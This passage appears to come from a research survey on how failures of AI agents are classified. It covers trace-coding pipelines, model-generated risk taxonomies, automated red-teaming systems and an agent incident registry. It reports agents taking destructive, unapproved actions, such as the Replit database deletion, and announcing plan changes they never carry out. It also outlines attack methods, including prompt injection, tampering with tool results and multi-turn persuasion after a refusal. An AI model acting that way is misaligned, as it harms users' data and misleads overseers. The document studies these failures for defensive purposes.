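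Annotators also need hindsight to find the critical step. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. In half the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and was beyond recovery by about step 12, but half showed no visible sign of trouble until about step 16. An annotator who starts from the first error message will therefore often label a symptom. Zhao and colleagues add that "unrecoverable" means only that they saw no recovery, not that recovery was impossible.

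Hand coding is slow. Annotators for AgentRx spent between 20 and 24 minutes on an average trace, or 62.5 hours on all 170.

### Automating the loop: AutoTraceGT

In August 2026, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, gave every stage to language models. Their pipeline, AutoTraceGT, works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 30 unused traces at random.
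2. Have a model open-code each trace in chunks of up to 50 messages. For each episode it writes a code of two to five words, the step numbers and a verbatim quotation, and it carries a memo from one chunk to the next.
3. Have a second model group the batch's codes into categories and describe how they are related.
4. Have a third model, the codebook manager, compare each new category with the running codebook and add it, merge it, split it or flag it. The manager logs each decision with a reason, and its instructions favor merging.
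5. Repeat from step 1 until two rounds in a row bring too few new categories.
6. Have a last model choose a core category and write an account of why runs succeed or fail.

The stopping rule uses the share of the manager's actions that add a category:

addition rate = categories added in the round / all the manager's actions in the round

AutoTraceGT stops when the rate is below 0.2 in two consecutive rounds. A round with three additions in 20 actions has a rate of 0.15, so two such rounds would stop the pipeline while it is still finding new categories. In 12 runs on SWE-agent, a corpus of software repair traces, the final rate had a median of 0.056 and a maximum of 0.167.

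The codebook starts empty, so every category in the first round is new and that round can't count as quiet. Coding can therefore stop after three rounds, or 90 traces, at the earliest. Two of the test corpora, GAIA and WebShop, contain only 50 traces each, so those runs must have used smaller batches or ended when the traces ran out.

The manager's instructions and the choice of coding model also affect the length of the list. On the same SWE-agent corpus, AutoTraceGT produced 20 categories with the original instructions and 26 when Lu and colleagues removed the preference for merging. The two lists were very similar in content, so the longer one mostly reflected finer divisions. With Gemini 3 Flash as the coding model, the median codebook had 11 categories.

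#### Agreement with human lists

Lu and colleagues report tests on more than 7,500 traces from six benchmarks, but the corpus sizes they list add up to 6,180. Earlier researchers had written a list of failure modes and an explanation of each failed trace for three of the benchmarks: ALFWorld, which simulates household chores; GAIA, which sets research questions for a general assistant; and WebShop, which simulates an online store.

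GPT-5 judged whether a human failure mode and an AutoTraceGT category described the same thing. Its prompt, which the appendix reproduces, asks whether a fix for one would also fix the other, and it rejects a match between a specific failure and a vague umbrella term. Three measures follow from these judgments:

- Recall is the share of human failure modes that AutoTraceGT's codebook covers.
- Precision is the share of AutoTraceGT's categories that have a counterpart in the human list.
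- Trace match is the share of traces whose human-written explanation fits at least one AutoTraceGT category.

| Benchmark | Human modes | AutoTraceGT categories | Recall | Precision | Trace match | Recall with one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 15 | 20 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% | 60.0% |
| GAIA | 11 | 17 | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% | 54.5% |
| WebShop | 10 | 13 | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% | 63.6% |

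The last column gives results for a simpler method, in which a model reads as many traces as fit into one prompt and writes the whole codebook at once. Repeated comparison clearly recovered more of the human lists than this method did. The exact percentages call for some caution because they do not follow from the category counts beside them. A recall of 75% on ALFWorld's 15 human modes, for example, would mean 11.25 modes.

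Low precision is ambiguous because a category without a human counterpart may be a mistake or a discovery. Two graduate students reviewed 17 unmatched categories and considered all of them real behaviors, and they agreed that 14 were related to failure. The students also checked the judge on 100 pairs. When both students disagreed with the judge, it had usually rejected a pair that they considered a match, so the true overlap is probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

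#### Patterns missing from the human lists

On ALFWorld, AutoTraceGT found "noncompliant inaction", in which the agent chooses no action although the task requires one. The human list had categories for invalid actions and impossible actions, but both apply only when the agent tries something.

On GAIA it found "signaled-but-unrealized shifts", in which the agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. The human scheme assigned each failure to one part of the agent, such as planning or action, but this failure lies between the two. It would also matter outside a benchmark, since a supervisor who reads the announcement will think the agent has changed course.

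The WebShop pattern was "mode oscillation without synthesis", in which the agent switches rapidly between paging through results and starting over without learning from either. Human annotators had put this under "inefficient plan", along with other kinds of waste that need different fixes.

A complete codebook cost between $0.74 and $1.91 with GPT-5-mini, which is a large saving. Lu and colleagues warn that language models may share blind spots and that people should treat the categories as hypotheses to review.

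### Saturation belongs to a corpus

Saturation shows only that more traces from the same source will add little, and traces from other sources may still require new categories. AgentRx reports that missing information from the user was the critical failure in a third of the τ-bench traces and in none of those from Magentic-One. Safety policies and access restrictions stopped nine of the 44 Magentic-One runs but were not the critical failure in any τ-bench or Flash run. A team that coded only τ-bench could have reached saturation without a category for blocked runs.

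MAST had the same limit. Barke and colleagues' automatic classifier gave 7.6% of 1,022 MAST traces a label with no MAST counterpart. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some of its failure modes can't arise in the shared workspaces that MAST covered. Conversely, three MAST modes (step repetition, lost conversation history and conversation reset) do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Spending longer coding the original traces would not have revealed either difference.

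Testing a set of categories on unfamiliar agents helps only if the tasks also differ. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) coded about 1,000 reports written by agents that search the web. The team declared saturation after 36 records from two new agents produced no new category. But both agents had worked on the same benchmark, so the check is little evidence that the categories cover other kinds of research. The team had also discarded concepts that fell below a frequency threshold, which removes rare failures before anyone can test for them.

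Random sampling can easily miss rare behavior, even within one corpus. Completing a SWE-agent codebook took six batches, or about 180 traces. A random sample of that size would miss a behavior that occurs in one trace in a thousand about 84% of the time. Lu and colleagues also tried choosing traces based on the codebook, which is closer to theoretical sampling, but kept random sampling partly because it reached saturation in the fewest batches. Random sampling is a sensible way to find common failures but a poor way to find rare, serious harms.

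#### A separate taxonomy for each system

If no corpus can represent another, a developer may need a list made from their own system. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of MAST's creators, proposed this in July in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* and called their method AdaMAST. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise advises engineers to build a taxonomy from the failures they can inspect.

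AdaMAST uses the same three axes for every system: faults in the software around the agents, faults in a particular agent's role, and gaps in knowledge of the subject. Language models read the system's traces and propose codes on each axis. They suggest some codes before checking individual traces, but keep these only if the traces support them. Four models then independently label held-out traces, and the pipeline accepts the taxonomy once their average agreement (kappa) on broad failure areas reaches 0.75 and the codes cover enough of the failures. If agreement is too low, the pipeline merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

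The researchers made taxonomies for six domains and measured their overlap with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = codes that both lists contain / codes that at least one list contains

The average overlap was 0.14. Two lists of 20 codes with five in common would score about the same, since they contain 35 distinct codes between them and 5 / 35 = 0.14. When the researchers mapped the codes onto broad families of failure, the overlap rose to 0.50.

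Part of this difference comes from AdaMAST's design, which requires codes for each role and subject area, so a mathematics system and a programming system would get different codes even if they failed in similar ways. Comparing repeated runs on the same system would show how much of the difference is real. AdaMAST's practical results are also mixed. On 50 software repair tasks, an agent that checked its work against its own taxonomy solved 35, compared with 34 when it used MAST's fixed list and 25 without any reflection. With Claude Code, the rates over three runs were 70.7% with its own taxonomy, 67.3% with the fixed list and 64.0% without reflection. The fixed list alone produced nearly all of the gain in the first case and about half in the second.

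### Clustering as a cheaper alternative

Developers with too many traces to code individually can group them automatically. A program turns each trace, or a summary of it, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm such as k-means then sorts the texts into a chosen number of groups, and a language model names each group based on a few of its texts.

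*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) describes an example from April 2026 in which a system of agents decided whether to grant requests for access. The system's developers clustered its final answers and got one cluster of 58 runs that allowed access unless a request was both unauthorized and untrusted, one of 37 apologies and refusals, and three with a single run each. A model wrote the labels from a sample of three traces per cluster, and the analysis treated the three single runs as negligible. Ignoring single runs may be reasonable when the goal is to improve typical performance, but in a search for harm, one of them could be the decision that let an intruder in.

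Clustering loses other information that coding keeps. K-means puts the whole refund trace into one group, although the researcher found three behaviors in it. It also groups texts with similar wording, so it may put a wrong refund and a correct one together if the agent reported both in the same words. And a cluster has no written definition that a second person could use to decide whether a new case belongs.

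*ProbeAgent* (2026) fixes some of these problems. It embeds a summary of each failure together with its cause and the action that would correct it, groups failures whose embeddings are close, and writes a description of each group. A language model then checks that the description fits every failure in the group and none of the nearest failures outside it. A failure may match several descriptions or none.

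Lu and colleagues compared how well simple clustering and AutoTraceGT's codes predict, from the first half of a trace, whether the run will fail. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect prediction. GPT-5-mini's codes scored much higher than clustering on web browsing (0.374 against 0.180) and slightly higher on software repair (0.350 against 0.305), but lower on customer service (0.151 against 0.268). Clusters may therefore be good enough for an early warning, but explaining what went wrong still requires a person or program to read the traces.

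### From a failed task to a harm

In most of the traces behind these lists, nobody is harmed. Language models play the customers in τ-bench, and nobody loses money on a wrong purchase in WebShop. The categories therefore describe ways of failing a task, which can happen without harm, and they can miss harm that an agent causes while completing its task.

Many failures harm nobody. An agent that refuses to choose an action leaves the chore undone, which is usually just a nuisance. AgentRx counts a run as a failure when a safety policy blocks it, although the block may have prevented harm.

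An agent can also cause harm in a run that succeeds. Terminal-Bench, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues used, passes a run if the final state satisfies its tests, regardless of the steps in between. An agent that uploads a private file on its way to the right answer would pass. Barke and colleagues analyzed only the 39 failures among 115 τ-bench runs, so their analysis would miss any harm in the 76 successful runs. AutoTraceGT covers such harm better because three of its corpora include successful runs.

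These categories also leave out severity. AgentRx's examples of detectable errors include an agent that miscounts the T-shirts in a product listing, which is a misinterpretation of tool output. The same category would fit Replit's agent if SaaStr's account is right that it misread empty query results before it deleted Lemkin's database. The category helps developers fix how agents read results, but a count of such errors doesn't measure the damage.

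The word "unrecoverable" can mislead in the same way. In trace coding, it means that the agent did not get back on course. Lemkin recovered his data even though Replit's agent never got back on course.

Benchmark traces are more informative about mechanisms. In AutoTraceGT's analysis of τ-bench, successful agents matched the customer's identity, records and payment status before they took an irreversible action. Failed agents often did this only after they had acted. In a live shop, the same habit could send money to the wrong people. To assign that mechanism to a category of harm, researchers also need to know what permissions the agent had, whose property it affected and whether anyone could undo the result, and the benchmark doesn't provide these facts. In the refund example, the trace ends before the shop finds out whether it can get its $60 back.

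*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) similarly treats errors, harms, risks and functional failures as separate units of classification. It argues that benchmarks show what a system might do but not which breakdowns recur in use.

### Traces from real deployment

Traces from real use would fill part of this gap. They show agents working with live permissions and real data, and users objecting when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns. Some of those interruptions may have prevented damage, and a benchmark without a user has no such interruptions. With enough traces, researchers could also estimate how often each failure happens in ordinary work.

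*Wink* (2026) derives a taxonomy from developers' sessions inside one company, where agents had access to more than a thousand tools through the Model Context Protocol. The sessions involved private tools, old code in many forms and the company's own procedures, and the paper reports failure modes that public datasets cannot show. But because the sessions are private, outsiders can't recode them to check whether they would arrive at the same categories.

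Companies have good reasons not to publish such records. A trace can contain customer data, passwords and source code, and Lu and colleagues note that analyzing logs with user content would require separate consent and a privacy review. Companies may also prefer not to publicize their agents' mistakes. They usually release summaries instead. For example, an Anthropic report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions relies on a privacy-preserving analysis.

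Anthropic's autonomy study shows how much a summary can leave out. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, had its model Claude score each for risk and autonomy, and grouped similar calls into clusters. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Staff could not read the underlying data, and the calls came without the rest of the session, so nobody could trace a mistake to its result. Staff also could not reliably tell real actions from simulated ones, and they suspected that many apparent data thefts, including some in the riskiest clusters, were safety tests. The study excludes clusters with too few calls or customers, so a kind of harm that had affected only one customer would not appear.

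## Categories generated by language models

Some researchers ask a language model to list things agents might do wrong, collect thousands of answers and sort them into categories. They do this because companies keep most traces of agents' real work private, and incident reports are written only after something has gone wrong. The method works even for jobs in which hardly anyone uses an agent yet.

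### A taxonomy of imagined workplace harms

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI agents in the workplace. They used 2,078 computer-based tasks from 209 job roles in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. One task of an acute care nurse, for example, is to diagnose conditions that could quickly become dangerous.

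GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was prompted to write up to five risk scenarios for each task. The prompt described a framework with three layers: the technical system, people's interaction with it, and wider effects on organizations and society. Each scenario had a severity level and was labeled either automation (the agent replaces the worker) or augmentation (the agent assists the worker). This produced 8,356 scenarios, about four per task.

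La Malfa and colleagues added 233 real cases: 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from a study that attacked live agents. They rewrote these in the same format and built the taxonomy as follows:

1. Match each scenario to the closest category in an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks, which has 12 categories and 48 sub-categories. GPT-4o-mini matched the scenarios it had written, and the researchers matched the real cases by hand.
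2. Look for recurring themes among the scenarios that matched nothing.
3. Add a theme as a sub-category if it fits an existing category, and otherwise create a new category.
4. Refine the definitions to make the boundaries clearer.

The finished taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 sub-categories. It necessarily covers every scenario in the collection, because new categories were created for any scenarios left over. The model supplied nearly all the scenarios and sorted the ones it supplied, while people decided which new categories to add.

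| Category | Generated scenarios | Share | Augmentation | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 2,558 | 30.6% | 69% | 88% |
| Capability erosion | 1,782 | 21.3% | 97% | 21% |
| Operational failures | 744 | 8.9% | 17% | 60% |
| Defective outputs | 666 | 8.0% | 57% | 35% |
| Reputational risks | 518 | 6.2% | 28% | 55% |
| Financial losses | 485 | 5.8% | 9% | 70% |
| Physical risks | 467 | 5.6% | 32% | 91% |
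| Discriminatory outcomes | 350 | 4.2% | 26% | 89% |
| Psychological and social risks | 339 | 4.1% | 88% | 25% |
| Strategic failures | 293 | 3.5% | 19% | 71% |
| Employment displacement | 82 | 1.0% | 1% | 93% |
| Societal functioning risks | 34 | 0.4% | 12% | 92% |
| Environmental and ecosystem risks | 30 | 0.4% | 3% | 84% |
| Manipulative behaviour | 8 | 0.1% | 38% | 50% |
| Geopolitical and security risks | 0 | 0% | – | – |

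Like many others, this list mixes mechanisms, such as "erroneous actions", with consequences, such as "financial losses". If an agent recommends the wrong drug and a patient falls ill, the case fits both "erroneous actions" and "physical risks". "Erroneous actions" may therefore rank first partly because cases tend to be sorted by what the agent did.

### Ratings by workers and by a second model

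La Malfa and colleagues recruited 45 workers from ten of the job roles. They drew ten scenarios at random for each role, and every worker rated the ten for their own job. The paper describes this as 450 scenarios, but the design yields 450 ratings of about 100 different scenarios, or 1.2% of the total. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then rated all 8,356 scenarios. They chose a model from another company because language models tend to rate their own writing too highly.

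| Average rating out of 5 | Workers | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Actionability | 3.62 | 3.37 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

The workers' ratings support the taxonomy, since people who know a job found the imagined risks to it believable. The ratings would be stronger evidence if the workers had also rated deliberately poor scenarios, which would show how low a score they were willing to give.

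To check Gemini's reliability, the researchers had GPT-4o rate 370 of the scenarios again. The two models rarely gave the same score, but when the researchers reduced the scale to positive, neutral and negative, the models agreed on plausibility in 98.9% of cases. High agreement was almost guaranteed, because Gemini's average of 4.81 means it rated at least nine in ten scenarios positively. If each model independently called 99% of scenarios plausible, they would agree on 98% by chance (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01).

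La Malfa and colleagues suggest that Gemini scored originality low because it recognized patterns from its training text. If they are right, GPT-4o-mini mostly listed risks that were already common in writing about AI. The workers may have found the same risks more original because they had read less of that writing.

None of the ten rating questions covered missing categories. A comparison with ten established risk classifications has a similar limit. The researchers looked for each of their 15 categories in those classifications and found no full match for operational or strategic failures in any of them. They did not look for categories that the other classifications have and theirs lacks.

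In a final check, 26 workers each sorted five scenarios using three taxonomies. They rated the new taxonomy slightly easier to use than the one it extends (5.75 against 5.46 out of 7). They could place 127 of the 130 scenarios in the new taxonomy and 125 in the older one.

### What the generator found and missed

The category that best supports the method is capability erosion, in which workers gradually lose skills, including the skill of supervising the agent. In 1,420 of the category's 1,782 scenarios, workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. Incident databases rarely include this kind of harm because no single event marks it, but a language model can describe it without such an event.

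Other researchers have independently raised the same concern. Microsoft's red team listed organizational knowledge loss in 2025. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the mental abilities that human oversight requires. *CART* (2026), a system for testing language models and agents, includes the category "oversight erosion" for human review that comes too late or has become too routine to control anything.

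The 21.3% is weak evidence of how common skill loss is. The researchers based their prompt on a framework that lists over-reliance among the ways agents can affect people, so they partly asked for this answer. The worry also dates back to at least 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about automation and the skills that people stop practicing. La Malfa and colleagues warn that the shares describe only their collection and may depend on the tasks, the prompt and the model.

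Only eight scenarios fell under manipulative behaviour, although OWASP's experts list misaligned and deceptive behaviour as one of their 17 threats. GPT-4o-mini may have portrayed agents mainly as tools that make mistakes. A prompt about a single office task is also unlikely to produce a scenario in which an agent deceives its users.

The category of geopolitical and security risks exists only because of the real incidents, since none of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell into it. The framework describes agents, goals, environments and workers, but not attackers, who appear in most of OWASP's threats. Some generated scenarios may still involve an attack that GPT-4o-mini classified by its consequence, such as a financial loss.

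### From categories to tests

A gap in a taxonomy matters more when software turns the categories into tests, as in *AgentDoG 1.5*. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) generates tests from a description of the agent and varies both the harmful outcome and the tools that lead to it.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, let language models write the taxonomy as well. Their system, VERA, works in four steps:

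1. A model reads about 800 research papers and builds three lists: risks, attack methods, and environments such as email or payment services. It adds an entry only if at least five papers or attack scenarios support it, and it merges entries that mean the same thing.
2. A model combines one entry from each list into a concrete violation. Data leakage, prompt injection and code hosting might become the exposure of protected passwords through a code-hosting service.
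3. A model sets up the starting conditions, such as an inbox that contains a password, and writes a short program that checks whether the violation happened.
4. A control agent talks to the agent under test for up to ten turns and changes tactics when it refuses. If the control agent reports success, the program looks for evidence in the simulated services, the tool calls or the agent's replies.

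The lists contain 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 environments, which allow 286,440 combinations. Feng and colleagues sampled ten environments for each pair of risk and method, filtered the results to 39,078 candidates and kept 1,600 tests. These tests cover at most about one in six of the 9,548 pairs.

The attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs on average across four agents, including Codex and Claude Code, and in 93.9% when the control agent could also tamper with tool results. These figures are stronger evidence than another model's opinion because the program prioritizes changes in the simulated services over what the agent wrote.

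The tests can detect only the harms that the taxonomy includes. Its eight main groups are integrity, system probing, privacy, privilege escalation, system abuse, malware, cyberattacks and harmful output. None covers the loss of skills, which a ten-turn conversation could not show anyway. The five-source rule also excludes any danger that only one paper describes.

Harm without an attacker has no clear place in the categories either. Each test has a benign version, but in that version the program checks only whether the agent completed its legitimate task, so a deletion like Replit's would count at most as a failed task. The Agent Incident Registry of Kumar and colleagues contains 92 failures without an attacker, so such cases are neither rare nor hypothetical.

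#### Human categories with model-written tests

In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) wrote the taxonomy themselves, using seven risk domains inspired by OWASP's work: governance, output quality, tool misuse, privacy, reliability, agent behavior and access control. An automated pipeline called SAGE-RT then generated 120 attack scenarios for each domain. A privacy scenario might begin with a harmless request for contact details and escalate to a demand for every customer's email address.

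The researchers ran the scenarios on a restaurant booking agent and a team of stock advice agents, testing each system with four models. GPT-4o judged each run against five to seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent had disclosed personal data without permission. The score is essentially the share of criteria that the system violated. Governance scores averaged 56.25% on both systems, while privacy scores averaged 37.5% for the restaurant agent and 65% for the stock advice agents.

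These percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to cause harm, because Kumar and colleagues first tried the scenarios on a cautious GPT-4 agent and replaced those that provoked no worrying behavior, which favors attacks that work. But Kimi K2, one of the four models, crashed during the access control tests on stock advice, and the researchers recorded a score of zero, which lowered the average for that domain from 15% to 11.25%.

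People reviewed the runs that GPT-4o scored above 0.6. This review removes false alarms but misses most of the harms that GPT-4o overlooked. The team also compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings on 200 responses per system and found weaker agreement on borderline cases. In that comparison, human reviewers could notice a harm that GPT-4o overlooked, provided their criteria didn't restrict them to the same seven domains.

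### The circularity argument

Language models did different parts of the work in these three projects.

| Project | Who wrote the categories | Who wrote the cases | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace taxonomy | Researchers, starting from an existing taxonomy | GPT-4o-mini, plus 233 real cases | Workers for a sample, Gemini for all generated scenarios |
| VERA | A language model, from research papers | Language models | Programs that a model wrote |
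| Seven-domain red teaming | Researchers, inspired by OWASP | An automated pipeline | GPT-4o, with human review of high scores |

The more of these jobs related models do, the stronger the following objection becomes:

1. Language models learn from overlapping text, so a harm that this text rarely describes is one that most of them will rarely propose.
2. A taxonomy built from their proposals will have no category for that harm.
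3. Software that generates tests from the taxonomy will write none for it.
4. If the harm occurs by accident during some other test, a related model acting as judge will overlook it or assign it to the nearest category.

The gap in the taxonomy will therefore not show up as an unmatched scenario, a failed test or a low rating, and the results would be the same if the taxonomy were complete.

The second and third premises are nearly true by definition, although a model can stray from its instructions and write an unexpected scenario. The first is a factual claim, and Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for it in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. They asked models to trace the long-term consequences of four products, including a companion chatbot and a talking toy. Meta's Llama 3.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 all wrote mostly about social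 effects and almost never about the environment. When human specialists later reviewed a list of generated risks for the toy, they added a plausible one that the models had missed, the electronic waste that mass adoption would cause.

The workplace scenarios have a similar gap, with only 0.4% about the environment. This may be because the prompts were about single tasks, so it isn't necessarily evidence of a shared blind spot.

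In the same study, the three models sorted consequences into risks and benefits with an agreement of 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Three human annotators reached 0.73. The models also matched the human majority well, so their agreement is not a sign of error. But it bears on the fourth premise, because it suggests that a second model provides a less independent judgment than a second person would.

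The argument shows that a shared blind spot would be invisible, but it can't show that an important one exists. People who write both the categories and the tests face the same problem. AgentDoG's original list, for example, had no category for destroyed data. The particular concern with models is that thousands of scenarios from one source can look like thousands of separate opinions.

### How far the replies reach

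One response is to use a judge model from a different company, as La Malfa and colleagues did with Gemini. This guards against a model's bias toward its own writing but does little about omissions, because a judge rates only the scenarios it receives. The low originality score Gemini gave also suggests that it had learned much the same material as GPT-4o-mini. Models from other companies would be more useful as additional generators of scenarios, although the missing environmental effects suggest that some gaps would remain.

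Human raters can identify harms that a model missed only if someone asks them to. The 45 workers could reject bad scenarios but had no way to report missing ones. Fröhling and colleagues did ask for missing risks. Repeated runs of their model produced few new risks after about 20 rounds, but seven specialists who then reviewed 85 generated risks for three of the products added 19 of their own. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse and the message never reached a school or the police.

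People also overlook some risks. Experts and laypeople working without AI produced shorter lists than the model did, and their lists contained no political or economic risks. Combining people and models works because they overlook different things. The choice of people therefore matters, since workers from one profession may share as many assumptions as two language models do.

Seeding the process with real incidents is the most direct way to add events that a language model might not generate. In the workplace taxonomy, real cases made up less than 3% of the collection but produced the only category that GPT-4o-mini had missed entirely. In CART, 57 of the 76 curated starting cases come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Those cases all involve an adversary, so a generator that varies them will mostly produce more attacks.

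Incident records also omit harms that nobody reports, such as the slow loss of skills that the model readily described. For publicly recorded harms, Kumar's team now uses its own registry. The team develops red-team scenarios from these records and compares the mechanisms of the recorded harms with the generated tests to find what the tests miss.

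## The Agent Incident Registry and its 487 public records

The Agent Incident Registry is a public catalogue of disclosed events involving AI agents. Each event has a permanent number; the Replit deletion, for example, is AIR-2025-0061. The numbering imitates CVE, the system that gives every known software vulnerability a single identifier for use in advisories and scanners. Kumar and colleagues analyzed the catalogue as it stood on September 5, 2026, when it held 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026.

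### From 602 candidates to 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 channels, including older incident databases, vulnerability advisories, write-ups by vendors and independent researchers, threat intelligence, the press, and court and regulatory records. The Agent Incident Registry's *About AIR* (2026) explains that they searched by type of source, not type of attack, and applied categories only afterwards. This reduces the influence of existing lists of attacks on which incidents are included. The search wasn't fully separate from categories, though, because some channels cover reports on particular problem areas, such as coding agents, browsers and supply chains.

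The search produced 602 candidates. The team looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, titles, vendors and dates, and one curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

Each record needs at least one source that the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. The team preferred original sources such as vendors, researchers and courts. Thirty records rely on secondary reports and carry a "medium confidence" label. The team could not retrieve a source for 52 leads, so it quarantined them and excluded them from all statistics. Members of the public can also submit a source, which goes through the same checks (Agent Incident Registry, *Submit an incident*, 2026).

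A quotation proves that a source made a claim, not that the claim is true. Hackaday's article on the Replit deletion wrongly reported that no rollback existed, yet it would satisfy the quotation rule as well as Lemkin's own posts do.

#### What qualifies as a record

The registry covers events involving a generative AI system or an autonomous machine, such as a self-driving vehicle. The system or machine must have acted, been the target of an exposure specific to AI, produced output that a person acted on, or undergone a security test. The event must also involve something particular to agents, such as tool use, retrieval of outside data or delegated authority.

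That last requirement explains most of the exclusions. The registry excludes text-only jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a chatbot to write something forbidden, unless a concrete security or safety control also failed. It excludes bias audits because they measure patterns in a model's answers, not the results of an action. It also excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data, and non-generative programs that rank people or decide their eligibility. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the registry therefore can't support general claims about automated discrimination.

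A record can describe an event, an attack campaign, a coordinated advisory or a distinct vulnerability. Several articles about one event are combined into one record, and a malware campaign with hundreds of infected files is also one record. If criminals later exploit a published vulnerability, the exploitation gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question of harm. Lemkin's interrupted project and an attack on thousands of companies each count as one record, so the number of records doesn't show how many victims there were.

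### Who acted, what triggered it and whether anyone was harmed

The registry's schema has four fields that matter most for interpreting its counts.

| Question | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent; a person relying on AI output; someone else, with the AI as target; nobody, because the source only elicited a response |
| How did the event become public? | In the wild; safety failure; responsible disclosure; research demonstration |
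| What triggered it? | Indirect prompt injection; direct prompt injection; malicious component; conventional vulnerability; misuse; physical environment; the agent's own action with no adversary; other |
| Did a real party suffer a consequence? | Yes; no |

Other fields cover the type of product, the agent's autonomy and any safeguards. The curators also map records to OWASP's agentic Top 10.

The AI Incident Database, a general database, also covers the Replit deletion, as *Incident 1152*. The incident's machine-assigned labels list AI as the cause, the outcome as unintentional, the timing as after deployment and the category as "lack of capability or robustness". The page's text describes what happened, but no label records how independently the agent was working or what triggered the deletion. Kumar and colleagues label the agent semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands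 without approval for each, but within a task that Lemkin had given it.

General databases record some of this information. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, wrote an optional taxonomy for the AI Incident Database. Annotators using it assign one of three levels of autonomy and record whether an event was a test or demonstration, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* also separates harm that occurred from harm that might occur. But the Replit page has only the MIT labels, so a search on CSET's fields would miss it.

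The OECD's monitor uses language models to distinguish incidents from hazards in news coverage and to write the details of each entry from its top three articles, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines incidents to include both harm and near harm. Kumar and colleagues add a requirement that every record address all of these questions, with "unknown" as an explicit answer.

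### Four disclosure classes

"In the wild" covers attacks and attempted attacks observed in real use. A safety failure involves no adversary, as in the Replit case. Responsible disclosure mostly covers vulnerabilities that researchers found in shipped products and reported. A research demonstration is a test that researchers ran themselves.

| Disclosure class | Records | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
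| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

A record's class predicts its outcome in all but 28 records. The exceptions are 18 attacks in the wild that harmed nobody, five safety failures that were near misses, and five research findings that involved consequences for real people. In one of these findings, a demonstration ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. In another, the evidence of realized harm is more than 30,000 downloads and use in company repositories, though a stricter curator might also have required evidence that the downloaders lost something.

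The overall 38% depends mostly on how many records came from each class, so it is not the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. Harm was realized in 179 of the 202 records of in-the-wild events and safety failures, but in only five of the 285 records of disclosures and demonstrations. If researchers published another 100 vulnerabilities without a victim, the overall share would fall to 31%, even though no agent in use would have become safer.

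The 95% figure for safety failures needs the same caution. An agent that nearly deletes a database seldom makes the news, so the figure doesn't mean that failures without an attacker almost always do damage. Estimating risk would require the total number of agents in use or of runs, including runs that ended well, and public disclosures don't contain that number.

The Agent Incident Registry's website invites standards bodies to use the data to "measure trends" and gives "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" as an example of a claim that a query could settle. A query could settle that claim only for the incidents in the registry, not for agents in general. Kumar and colleagues are more careful in their paper, where they treat changes from year to year as changes in what people disclosed.

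The share of records with realized harm also depends on who acted. It is 33% for the 380 records in which the agent acted, 42% for the 69 in which the AI was the target, and 86% for the 36 in which a person acted on the AI's output. For claims about AI agents, Kumar and colleagues use a narrower group of 336 records in which a generative system acted, of which 81 (24%) involve realized harm. This share is lower than 33% because the group excludes 44 records of non-generative physical systems, 43 of which involve realized harm.

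### The apparent effect of autonomy

Within those 336 records, the share with realized harm rises with autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. A reader might conclude that autonomy makes agents more dangerous.

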